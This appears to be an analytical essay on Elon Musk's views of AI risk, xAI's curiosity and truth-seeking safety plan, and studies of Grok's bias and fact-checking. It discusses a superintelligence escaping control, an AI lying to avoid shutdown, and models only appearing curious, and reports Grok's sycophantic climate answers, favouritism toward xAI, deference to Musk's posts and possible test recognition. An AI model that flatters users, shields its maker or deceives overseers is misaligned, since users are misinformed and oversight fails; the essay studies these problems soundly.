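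Thiel's views have changed more than the others'. In the 2000s he was one of the main donors to Yudkowsky's research institute, which at first hoped to build a superintelligence safely and later concluded that nobody knew how. He now treats extinction as one of several real dangers, but he thinks people who worry about it pay too little attention to the risk of a totalitarian world state. Verdon is the hardest to compare with the rest because he does not think humanity has to stay biological for the future to go well. Andreessen calls humans "the apex predator" and writes that the lightning works for us. Verdon and Andreessen both want AI built faster, but only Andreessen promises that people will remain in charge.

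Musk takes the risk more seriously than any of the others. He signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, founded xAI the same year, and has several times put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. On Jones's figures, with γ at 2, a risk of that size is far too large to accept for faster growth, or even for infinite wealth. It is worth taking only if AI would also make people live much longer.

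## What is xAI's stated mission, and would it make superintelligence safe?

xAI's stated mission is to understand the universe. Musk also treats the mission as a safety plan, because he thinks an AI that cares above all about discovering the truth would want to keep humanity around. He expects people to lose control of AI within about ten years, and after that their safety would depend on what the AI wanted.

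### From a "good AGI" to a "sentient sun"

Musk explained xAI's mission in a live audio talk on Twitter in July 2023. He said the company would build "a good AGI" whose purpose was to understand the universe, and that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*).

The language became grander in February 2026, when SpaceX bought xAI. Musk wrote that the two companies were "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe" and to extend the light of consciousness to the stars (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). He probably meant huge amounts of solar-powered computing in space, since the same post promoted data centres in orbit as a main benefit of the merger. But "sentient" is an odd word for a data centre, because a sentient machine would have experiences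 of its own. Consciousness could then spread to the stars without any people going there.

The current wording comes from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus the company filed on 1 June before selling shares to the public. The combined company wants to establish life on more than one planet, find out what the universe is really like, and carry "the light of consciousness" to other stars. The AI's role is to advance scientific discovery. The mission statement no longer mentions the sentient sun, and the Sun appears only as a source of power.

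SpaceX defines truth seeking in the filing as "the active, relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality", grounded in evidence, logic, empirical data and first-principles thinking. First-principles thinking means working a problem out from basic facts, such as the laws of physics, instead of accepting what an industry assumes. SpaceX credits this approach for its cheap rockets. The next sentence of the filing gives a more modest goal, which is to explain "what the universe appears to be doing, as accurately as current knowledge allows".

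An AI that met this definition would revise its beliefs when the evidence changed, and would not adopt a belief because it was popular or polite. The standard is sensible, but its parts can conflict. Nobody can work out from first principles whether a vaccine is safe, because the answer depends on trials that other people ran. A model that has learned to distrust experts may do worse than one that trusts them. SpaceX also claims that posts on X make Grok, xAI's chatbot, more truth-seeking by supplying fresh information and diverse viewpoints, but those posts contain plenty of rumours too.

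The definition covers how the AI should form beliefs. It doesn't specify what the AI should do with what it learns or require the AI to be honest about itself. In the overview where the definition appears, SpaceX justifies truth seeking as the way to understand the universe and lists it among the company's competitive advantages. SpaceX does not repeat Musk's claim there that truth seeking is also the safest way to build AI.

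### Why Musk built a laboratory anyway

Musk says he feared that people would lose control of AI, and that Google co-founder Larry Page called him a speciesist, meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species. He repeated the story in a December 2026 interview with Tablet magazine, which the Chinese site 虎嗅网 translated in *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). In 2015 he helped found OpenAI as an open-source non-profit to counterbalance Google.

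The plan worked badly by his own standards. OpenAI became one of the leaders of the race, and some of its researchers left to found Anthropic, which became another. According to RTVI's *«А как быть с дефицитом ресурсов?»*, Musk told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, in July 2026 that he had unintentionally sped up AI development. A world in which Google alone led might have been more dangerous. But his first attempt to make AI safer by adding a competitor is poor evidence that a second would work.

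Musk made the second attempt in 2023, the year he signed the pause letter. He said he would pause superintelligence if he could. At xAI's launch he called AGI inevitable and said that spectators don't get to decide the outcome. He also objected to a "unipolar" future in which one company monopolised AI. In October 2026 he gave the biographer Walter Isaacson much the same explanation, according to another Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He said that no individual could halt a global race, so he could either watch or take part, and that taking part might give him some way to correct its course.

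Musk could consistently ask for a pause and then build a laboratory, because his rivals would carry on if he alone held back. But in the July 2026 interview he said he sometimes thought that "even if there was a stop button, we probably shouldn't press it", as quoted in NDTV's *Elon Musk Believes Humans Will Lose Control In A Decade*. A button that stopped everyone would stop his rivals too, so competition with them can't be his reason for going ahead in that case. His view hasn't settled, since by September he was backing a call from Anthropic's chief executive to slow frontier AI development.

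Musk gave his most puzzling explanation in August 2026, when SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers. The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor* reports that he told Cursor's staff in a video meeting that his AI unit had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing. He also told them that AI models would inevitably become too capable for humans to control. Vesti.bg's *Мъск* paraphrases him as saying that this made it especially important for his company to develop advanced AI before its competitors did. His exact words are uncertain because The Information relied on five anonymous insiders, as Pearl (2026) notes in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*.

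Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, asked why it matters who builds the AI first if everyone will lose control of it anyway. One answer is that a company might shape an AI's goals before losing control of it, and those goals might last. But this helps only if xAI knows how to give an AI good goals, does it better than Anthropic or Google would, and finishes early enough to make a difference. Musk said xAI was behind, and a company hurrying to catch up has less time to get the goals right. Building the AI first also fits poorly with his 2023 objection to a unipolar future, unless he only wants xAI to be one of several companies that build it at the same time.

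Musk may also have less noble motives. In July 2025 he said he would want to be there to see advanced AI even if it proved bad for humanity (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, thinks Musk approaches the risk in ways that let him justify his actions and sleep at night. That could be true of anyone who runs an AI company, and we can't judge from it whether Musk's plan would work.

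### How dangerous does he think it is, and how soon?

In October 2024, while raising money for xAI, Musk said that AI was "most likely going to be great" but that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance "that it goes bad" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* reports that he maintained that estimate in the July 2026 interview. According to RTVI, however, when Minton Beddoes reminded him of the figure, he replied only that the risk was still there and wasn't zero. In December he again told Tablet that the chance of a superintelligence escaping control and destroying everyone was not zero, according to Ведомости's *Маск* (2026). The 10 to 20 per cent is therefore an old figure that he has not withdrawn, and it is only a personal judgement. Alexey Lukatsky, a security consultant whom RTVI interviewed, pointed out that nobody has a record of 100 earlier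 civilisations that built AGI, 17 of which perished.

In July 2026, Musk expected AI to exceed the combined intelligence of all humans in about five years, around 2031, and thought it unlikely that humans would still be in charge by 2036. The first forecast is hard to check because nobody knows how to add up human intelligence. Lukatsky's more careful version is that AI systems might well outperform almost any individual at a very wide range of intellectual tasks by the early 2030s.

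According to 赵, in *马斯克最新访谈*, Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he would board a rocket that had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of exploding. Musk said yes, and added that all we can do is make the bad outcome less likely. But a rocket passenger accepts the risk for himself, while Musk's companies are helping to expose everybody to the risk from superintelligence, so Häggström's point about consent applies here too. Fortune (2026) reported that, for now, Musk wants the leading companies to talk about safety every few weeks and review one another's models before release, with government as a last resort.

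### The curiosity argument

None of those measures would restrain a superintelligence that people could no longer control. For that, Musk relies on curiosity. In 2023 he said that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system put together were probably less interesting than we are. His argument has five steps:

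1. xAI trains an AI whose strongest aim is to understand the universe.
2. An AI with this aim values whatever it can learn from.
3. It can learn more from a world that contains humanity than from one that doesn't.
4. If it destroyed humanity, it would lose this source of knowledge for good.
5. It therefore preserves humanity, even when nobody can force it to.

The argument is attractive because it doesn't require people to stay in control or to write a complete list of human values, which philosophers have never agreed on. The third step is also plausible, because a city contains far more to study than a dead planet of the same mass, and an AI that killed everyone would lose the chance to observe what they would have done.

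But the third step compares all of humanity with none of it. A superintelligence could choose anything in between.

### How many people would a curious AI keep?

Statisticians measure how much an experiment should teach with expected information gain. If Θ is the thing someone wants to know, a is an action such as running an experiment, and o is its result, then

EIG(a) = H(Θ) − E[H(Θ | o)].

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. To calculate it, multiply the probability p of each possible answer by log₂ p, add up the results and change the sign. A fair coin flipped and hidden under a cup has an entropy of one bit, which falls to zero once you see the coin. The first term in the formula is the uncertainty before the action, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the result. Looking under the cup gains one bit, or half a bit on average if the light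 works only half the time.

This formula is a natural way to make "maximally curious" precise, though Musk has not proposed it. The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration.

Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources. Each unit can either support one person or build one scientific instrument. The AI can answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions by studying humans, with each answer worth one bit, and each person it studies answers half of the questions still open. The first person provides 500 bits, the second 250 and the third 125. Each instrument provides 8 bits about something else, such as distant stars.

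| People kept | Instruments built | Bits from people | Bits from instruments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 |
| 6 | 94 | 984 | 752 | 1,736 |

Musk's premise is true in this example. A world full of people provides 1,000 bits, and a world without them provides only 800. Even so, the AI learns most by keeping six people and turning everything else into instruments. The sixth person adds more than an instrument would (about 16 bits), but the seventh adds less (slightly under 8). If the AI had a million units of resources instead of 100, it would still keep only six people. Those six wouldn't be safe for long either. Once the AI had learned 984 of the 1,000 bits, it would have little left to learn from them, and it would learn more by using the resources that feed them to build more instruments.

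A defender of Musk could reasonably object that people are not a fixed list of questions, because civilisations keep producing new music, science and arguments, and six people can't do much of that. If every extra person reliably provided 10 new bits, the AI would keep all 100. But then humanity would survive only as long as it stayed more informative than whatever the AI could build instead, such as a better telescope.

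Another reply is that a superintelligence could easily keep humanity alive. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving us our share. I think this is the strongest defence of the argument, because even a slight interest in people might be enough. It helps least at the beginning, when all the AI's factories and power stations would be on Earth, competing with people for land and energy. According to the prospectus, SpaceX hopes for a civilisation that eventually uses the full energy output of its star. An AI with that goal would need a particular reason to make an exception for Earth.

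### What preserving humanity leaves out

Musk told Isaacson that a superintelligence would treat people much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance instead of ruling them. But chimpanzees are endangered even though humans find them fascinating, because people also wanted their forests. A defender could say, with some truth, that humans are not maximally curious and that we became better at conservation as we learned more. Even so, humans still set the reserve's boundaries, and the chimpanzees have no control over them.

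Musk's conclusion is about the survival of the human species, so it would hold even if a superintelligence kept only a few thousand people in a reserve, or a single breeding colony. But most people care at least as much about their own lives, their children and their freedom to decide how to live.

A curious AI might also harm the people it kept alive by experimenting on them. Scientists usually learn more from experiments than from watching, and an epidemic or a famine would teach the AI a good deal about human behaviour. The formula for information gain does not include pain. Laboratory mice are a useful comparison, since researchers keep millions of them alive because they are so informative. Shin brings up the 1967 short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a supercomputer wipes out humanity except for five people, whom it tortures for eternity. That comparison is weaker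 because the computer seems to act from boredom or revenge rather than curiosity.

A curious AI might not need living people if it had good enough records. In the Tablet interview, Musk proposed storing copies of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space in case of catastrophe. This is a sensible precaution, but a curious AI with excellent records of our civilisation would have one less reason to protect us. It could also design new creatures that taught it more than we do.

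### Could anyone train an AI to be curious?

Even if curiosity were the right goal, xAI would still have to train the system to be curious. Companies usually train a language model to predict text and then reward it for answers that score well with human raters or automatic checks. To train for curiosity, xAI would need a way to score it. Nobody can calculate expected information gain about the whole universe, since that would require a list of every possible theory and the probability of each.

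Researchers have therefore used simpler substitutes, such as rewarding an agent for encountering things it failed to predict. This method has a well-known flaw, the "noisy TV" problem. Random static is impossible to predict, so an agent that finds a television showing static may watch it forever. Rewarding expected information gain avoids this problem in principle, because the agent learns nothing about anything else from static, but only if the agent can calculate the expected gain.

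It is also unclear which facts a curious AI should value. The exact position of every grain of sand on a beach contains an enormous amount of information, so an AI that valued all information equally might devote itself to mapping beaches. Musk presumably wants one that cares more about gravity and civilisations, but somebody has to decide how much more. The curiosity plan was appealing because it seemed to avoid such judgements about what matters.

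xAI would then have to find out whether the training had worked. Rewarding a model for answers that seem curious may make it curious or may only teach it to appear so, and it would be hard to tell which had happened until the model was powerful enough to act without human control. In July 2023, days before Musk's talk, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike of OpenAI wrote that nobody had a way of steering a potentially superintelligent AI, and that humans would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Their warning applies to curiosity as much as to any other goal.

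### Knowing the truth and wanting good things

Musk usually mentions curiosity and truth-seeking together, but curiosity is a goal, while truth-seeking, as SpaceX defines it, is a way of forming beliefs. True beliefs can serve almost any goal. A doctor and a poisoner, for example, may know the same facts about arsenic. Bostrom argued more generally in his 2014 book that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal.

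The boldest reply is that morality is part of the truth. If there are objective facts about right and wrong, an AI that relentlessly pursued the truth would eventually discover that it ought not to kill us. This argument requires that such facts exist, that the AI finds them, and that it then cares about them. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because an AI could believe that killing us is wrong and do it anyway, just as many people eat meat despite believing that it is wrong.

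A more modest reply is that many of the worst things people have done depended on false beliefs, so an AI that saw the world accurately would at least avoid those. I find this convincing up to a point. Truth-seeking should make an AI less likely to cause a disaster by mistake, but it wouldn't protect against an AI that causes one on purpose, and accurate beliefs would make an AI with a harmful goal more effective at pursuing it.

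### Is it dangerous to teach an AI falsehoods?

Musk's second argument is about the dangers of falsehood. He told Isaacson that if developers force a model to accept two contradictory statements as true, they will drive it insane. His example was HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001*. HAL had orders to take the crew to their destination and to hide the purpose of the mission from them. Its solution was to kill the crew and deliver their bodies.

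In its simplest form, the argument is that if developers train an AI to assert something false because the truth is awkward, the falsehood clashes with other things the AI has learned. A capable AI would then look for a way to reconcile them, and some of the ways it might find are terrible.

This has some basis in standard logic, where anything follows from a contradiction. A perfectly strict reasoner that accepted a contradiction could therefore prove that it ought to kill the crew. Language models, however, are not strict reasoners. They learn from an internet full of people contradicting one another and still mostly function normally.

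HAL is also a strange example for Musk to choose, because HAL had no false beliefs and knew the purpose of the mission. It failed because its orders conflicted and it had no rule that put the crew's lives first, which is a fault in its goals. Permission to tell the crew the truth might have helped, but more truth-seeking would not have.

A better version of the argument is about deception. When developers train a model to say things that it has good reason to think are false, it may learn to say one thing while acting on another. That would make it harder to supervise the model by asking it questions, as people hope to do. An honest AI would make nearly every other kind of safety work easier, since researchers could ask it what it was planning and believe the answer. Musk is right about this, and the case for honesty does not depend on whether an AI would find humans interesting.

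But an AI could seek the truth without telling it, as spies often do. An AI that valued understanding above everything would have a reason to lie to anyone who planned to switch it off, because it would learn nothing afterwards. The argument also gives developers no reason to let a model answer every question, since a model can decline to explain how to make nerve gas without saying anything false.

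Most importantly, truth may not be enough to make superintelligence safe, even if lies are dangerous. Landymore doubts that Musk is the right person to apply the principle, citing Grok's racist output.

### What Musk has added to the plan

Musk no longer relies on curiosity and truth alone. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’* reports that he told Isaacson people should put fewer dystopian stories about AI on the internet. In the same conversation he joked, "I hope AI is nice to us." He worries that a model trained on many stories about machines turning on their makers may learn to expect that role. This is plausible, since models do learn from their training data, but a superintelligence that a few such stories could turn against us would not be safe even without them.

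He has also suggested that a superintelligence might need humans as a backup, because digital systems could turn out to be fragile, whereas humans have proved that they can survive on Earth, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most*. In one way this is a better reason to keep humans than curiosity, because it doesn't depend on humans staying interesting. But a backup would require rather few people, and the reason would weaken as robots, such as the humanoid ones Tesla is building, learned to do the repairs.

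His most important addition is a set of values. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) reports that he told Tablet he wanted to imbue AI with American values, including freedom of action and thought, free expression and reward for merit. He also suggested that an AI could aim to maximise the total freedom of action of all humanity. This would be a much safer goal than curiosity if anyone could instil it. An AI that pursued it would have no reason to keep only six people, because the dead have no freedom of action. The goal would still need work, because the AI might enslave a minority if the majority gained enough freedom to raise the total.

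An AI would also not come to value freedom just by studying the universe. Musk concedes that these values "are not worldwide", which is why he wants developers to put them in deliberately. Like every other frontier developer, xAI would then have to choose a set of values, express them precisely and make sure that a system far cleverer than its makers kept them. The company would also have to decide what a curious AI should do about people who refuse to take part in its experiments.

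## How truth-seeking has Grok been in practice?

Grok, xAI's chatbot, checks facts about as well as the other main fact-checking bot on X, and on many political questions its answers resemble those of rival models. But Grok adjusts some factual answers to suit the user, and xAI's models defend xAI more than six other companies' models defend their own makers. xAI has had to withdraw instructions after Grok spread a conspiracy theory and praised Hitler.

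### How developers shape a chatbot's views

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) explains how a chatbot picks up political views in training. The text it learns to predict contains opinions as well as facts, and the people who rate its answers rely partly on their own judgement. These raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the model may learn to agree with whoever is talking to it, which researchers call sycophancy.

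The developer can also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation. This is the easiest part to change, since one employee can edit a sentence in minutes. Grok 4's prompt, which *Don't Change My View* (2025) reprints, allowed the model to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". Even with such an instruction, the model still depends on what it learned in training and on the posts and web pages it looks up to determine what is true.

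### What happened in 2025

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) recounts that in February 2025 Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, acknowledged that someone had changed Grok's prompt to exclude sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI called the change unauthorised. The change is hard to reconcile with any idea of truth-seeking, since it ruled out sources because their conclusions were unwelcome.

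On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions on X. One was a baseball podcast's question about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's usual code review (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025)). xAI reversed it, published Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and promised round-the-clock monitoring, but did not name the person responsible. SpaceDaily noted that Musk had accused South African leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", but this does not show that he ordered the change.

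Grok also cast doubt on the Holocaust's death toll that week. xAI did not make clear at the time whether the same edit was the cause, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

The worst episode began over the July holiday weekend, when xAI added an instruction to Grok's public prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Grok then called itself "MechaHitler", praised Adolf Hitler and generalised broadly about people with Jewish surnames. xAI removed the line on Tuesday 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and paused the bot's replies that evening. In its first statement, xAI promised to ban hate speech and added that "xAI is training only truth-seeking" (Bloomberg Government's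 *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025)).

On the Saturday, xAI apologised and blamed a different set of instructions. It said an update late on 7 July had accidentally revived old code, which stayed live for 16 hours (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). The old instructions told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and to understand the tone and context of posts (Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*). xAI said these instructions had left Grok open to influence from extremist posts. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The company deleted the old code and published a new prompt.

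xAI also said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model (The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*). That may be true of what changed on 7 July, but instructions like these could hardly have produced praise of Hitler if the model had not already learned to imitate people who praise him. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models start out by training on unfiltered online data and don't precisely understand their prompts. Whichever instruction did the damage, telling Grok to care less about political correctness did not make it more accurate. It seems to have copied a different group of people instead.

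xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and users soon noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving an opinion on a contested subject such as Israel and Gaza. xAI explained that the model, which had no opinion of its own, had gone looking for its maker's, and the company changed the prompt to require independent analysis. If this explanation is right, nobody told Grok to defer to Musk. In one way that is more worrying than a bad instruction, because there was no line for xAI to delete.

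In November 2025, Grok started praising Musk extravagantly, ranking him among the greatest minds in history and rating him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed adversarial prompting, meaning questions designed to trick a model, and many of the replies later disappeared. Some of the questions were leading, but a truth-seeking model should be able to answer leading questions accurately.

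### Do Grok's answers depend on who is asking?

Users noticed the failures of 2025 because they were strange. In 2026, Timoneda looked for subtler failures in a preregistered experiment of 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. In most conversations, a scripted user revealed a political position through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 10 and agreed 94 per cent of the time.

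On climate change, a score of 10 meant full agreement with the scientific consensus. The table shows the average scores for users who revealed nothing about themselves and for users at either extreme.

| System | Nothing revealed | Strong sceptic | Strongly accepts the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 10.00 | 9.98 | 10.00 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 9.84 | 9.82 | 9.94 |
| DeepSeek | 10.00 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
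| Mistral | 10.00 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Gemma (Google) | 10.00 | 9.47 | 10.00 |
| Grok (xAI) | 9.64 | 6.78 | 8.35 |

Grok could state the consensus on climate change, and gave nearly the full answer to a user who had revealed nothing about themselves. With sceptics, it usually granted that humans cause climate change but played down how serious it is. Between 22 and 31 per cent of its answers to sceptics agreed with them outright. Each push for a direct answer moved Grok 0.85 points back towards the evidence. Gemma had a different weakness, declining to take a position with sceptics about half the time.

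Grok did much better on Nazism. A year after the MechaHitler posts, it condemned Nazism as firmly to a sympathiser as to a neutral user, scoring 10 in both cases.

The abortion scale ran from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Grok refused to take a position in 85 per cent of its answers. When it did take one, it averaged about 0 with strong conservatives, agreeing with them, and 4 with strong liberals, which is near the middle. GPT answered almost everyone, and its averages ran from 4.8 with strong conservatives to 8.4 with strong liberals. Grok's result rests on only 122 answers, and the pattern could disappear if Grok would have taken different positions where it refused. Grok was also the only system whose later answers on gun control followed the user's position on abortion, although the user had said nothing about guns.

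Timoneda had run the same abortion script on an older release, Grok 3, in February 2026. After two requests for a direct answer, it averaged 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives, so it agreed with both sides. By July, Grok 4.3 averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 with strong liberals while still agreeing with conservatives. If refusals count as a neutral 5, the overall average barely moved, from 5.10 to 4.72, so an ordinary test of bias would have missed the change. This comparison used a single AI judge and was not part of the preregistered plan. It also doesn't show whether xAI intended the change or caused it by accident while training the model for something else.

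### Is Grok right-wing?

Grok looks less distinctive in studies that don't vary the user. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write about 107 policy proposals before Sweden's 2026 election and collected 148,302 texts. Grok differed most from the other models on migration, crime and gender. But all six models, including Grok, were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats among Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, though the differences in distance between parties were not statistically significant.

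In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), Grok 4.3 resembled OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on climate change and Ukraine but was more willing to write texts supporting the United States and Israel. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models through role-play, and seven leaned left. Grok, the eighth, leaned slightly right on average, but its answers varied so much that the lean was not statistically significant.

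Grok seems somewhat more conservative than its rivals on particular subjects and with particular users, but calling it a right-wing model would go too far. Averaging its answers would hide the behaviour that matters most for truth-seeking, which is giving two people different accounts of the same facts.

### How Grok treats xAI

A company that wants its AI to follow the evidence should accept unflattering evidence about itself. Finke and Casper tested whether AI models favour the companies that made them. They asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories involving those companies, using 25 different ways of asking, and had other AI models score how favourable the replies were. They then calculated how much more favourable the replies were when a story was about the model's own maker, adjusting for how bad each story was and how favourable each model was in general.

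On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (the most possible), xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear favouritism. One of the stories was a blog post about Grok consulting Musk's posts. When asked how the user should treat xAI in light of it, Grok 4.3 replied "No changes needed" and credited the company for its transparency and speed. Finke and Casper picked this reply because it was unusually favourable.

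The tests could not show whether xAI trained its models to protect the company. Favouritism might also come from company documents in the training data, or from a model's tendency to promote itself. At each of the four companies whose models showed favouritism, the newest model showed the least. This may be real progress, or newer models may be better at recognising a test.

### Is Grokipedia less biased than Wikipedia?

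In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. Musk had long complained that Wikipedia was biased to the left and called it "Wokepedia", but much of Grokipedia came from Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025), by Triedman and Mantzarlis, classed 56 per cent of the articles it collected as derived from Wikipedia, with an average similarity of 90 per cent.

Grokipedia's remaining articles were 13 times as likely as Wikipedia's versions to cite a source that Wikipedia's editors had blacklisted. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times. These were a tiny share of its citations, and it relied more than Wikipedia on academic and government sources. A reference work has little reason to rely on Stormfront for facts, though Wikipedia's editors are not neutral judges in this comparison.

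*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of American politicians in February and again in November 2026, when the sample included 1,614 politicians. For each sentence, a language model estimated the probability that the author supported conservatives and the probability that the author supported liberals. A biography's lean is the average difference between these two probabilities across its sentences. In February, Grokipedia's version leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89 per cent of Republicans, but for only 53 per cent of Democrats.

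This looks like favouritism towards one party, but the politicians' voting records suggest another explanation. Political scientists use votes in Congress to place members on a scale from about −1, the most liberal, to about +1, the most conservative. For the 1,022 politicians with such a score, the average difference between the two encyclopedias was

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score.

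A conservative with a score of 0.6 therefore moves 0.20 to the right, while a liberal with a score of −0.6 moves 0.07 to the left. The shift is zero at about −0.3, which helps explain why the average Democrat's biography hardly changes. Grokipedia makes conservatives sound more conservative and strong liberals more liberal, on top of a smaller shift to the right for everyone. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may be writing about each politician the way that politician's supporters would.

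They also checked whether Grokipedia helped Musk's candidates. It shifted Republicans by 0.172 in races where his super PAC had spent at least $100,000, and by 0.156 in similar races without his money. The difference is well within the margin of error, and this is one of the better results for Grokipedia's independence from Musk.

The study's main weakness is that the language model can't distinguish describing a politician's views from endorsing them. Both encyclopedias record that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law restricting abortion. Grokipedia adds that he is "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and those words raise the estimated probability of a conservative author from almost zero to almost one. The phrase is informative, because DeWine has long opposed abortion, but also slightly partisan, because "pro-life" is the movement's own name for itself.

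*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) measured neutrality by asking four AI models to rate 1,394 pairs of articles about members of governments around the world. The models rated 39 per cent of Grokipedia's articles as biased, against 29.7 per cent of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia favoured politicians from parties on the economic right and was harder on those from parties that support gay rights. Wikipedia favoured politicians from parties that support gay rights and immigration. Musk's complaint about Wikipedia is therefore partly right, but a politician's ideology explained 22 per cent of the variation in ratings of Grokipedia's articles and only 6 per cent for Wikipedia's.

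Grok 4, one of the four judges, also rated Grokipedia as slightly more biased than Wikipedia. The definition of neutrality came from Wikipedia's own policy and might have favoured Wikipedia, but most ratings stayed the same when Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition for a sample of 100 pairs. They did not compare the judges' ratings with those of human readers.

Both studies concentrate on politicians, who are probably a harder test than most subjects. Across all 98,013 biographies that Koch and Posztos matched, the average shift was only 0.002. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) likewise found mostly small differences in how the two encyclopedias judge people and groups, and the larger differences were in American politics.

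### Checking facts on X

Grok's most encouraging results come from fact-checking. X users often reply to a post with "@grok is this true?", and the bot answers publicly, usually within seconds. *@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, examined 1.67 million requests to Grok and Perplexity, a rival AI search company, between February and September 2025. On 100 posts that human fact-checkers also rated, Grok agreed with them 54.5 per cent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 per cent. The humans agreed with one another only 64 per cent of the time. *Fact-check?*, by Wack and Warren (2026), reports that a later version of the study, using 188 posts, found 57.9 per cent agreement between Grok 3 and the humans, and 59.3 per cent among the humans themselves.

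People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats. Even so, Grok rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. Perplexity did too, and earlier work with human fact-checkers had found the same pattern. The opposite result would have been more likely if Grok had mainly been flattering these users or Musk. In a separate experiment with 1,592 Americans, the bots' fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do.

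These results don't necessarily contradict Grok's performance on climate change. A person who tags Grok under a post reveals much less about themselves than Timoneda's scripted users did, so Grok has less to adapt to.

Grok has fact-checked poorly when news was moving fast. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) covered the war's first days, and Chopra's *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* (2025) reported that Grok's answers were inaccurate and contradictory.

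Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026. When Grok gave a clear verdict on a post, it judged the post true 51 per cent of the time, so it wasn't simply siding with people's doubts. In a sample, Perplexity agreed with 84 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 per cent of its "false" ones, although two models can share a mistake. Only 30 per cent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. About 60 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. SpaceX's definition of truth-seeking requires evidence, but most of these answers gave readers no easy way to check it.

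### Who decides what counts as biased?

Musk says that rival companies train their models to be politically correct and that Grok corrects for this. There is some evidence that models lean left. Timoneda cites research that placed 25 of 26 models in the left-libertarian quadrant of a popular political questionnaire, though other research found that models that lean left on questionnaires vote like moderates on real Swiss referendums. But a left-leaning answer can still be true. The scientific consensus on climate change is closer to the left's views than to the right's, so pulling every answer towards the political centre would make a model less accurate.

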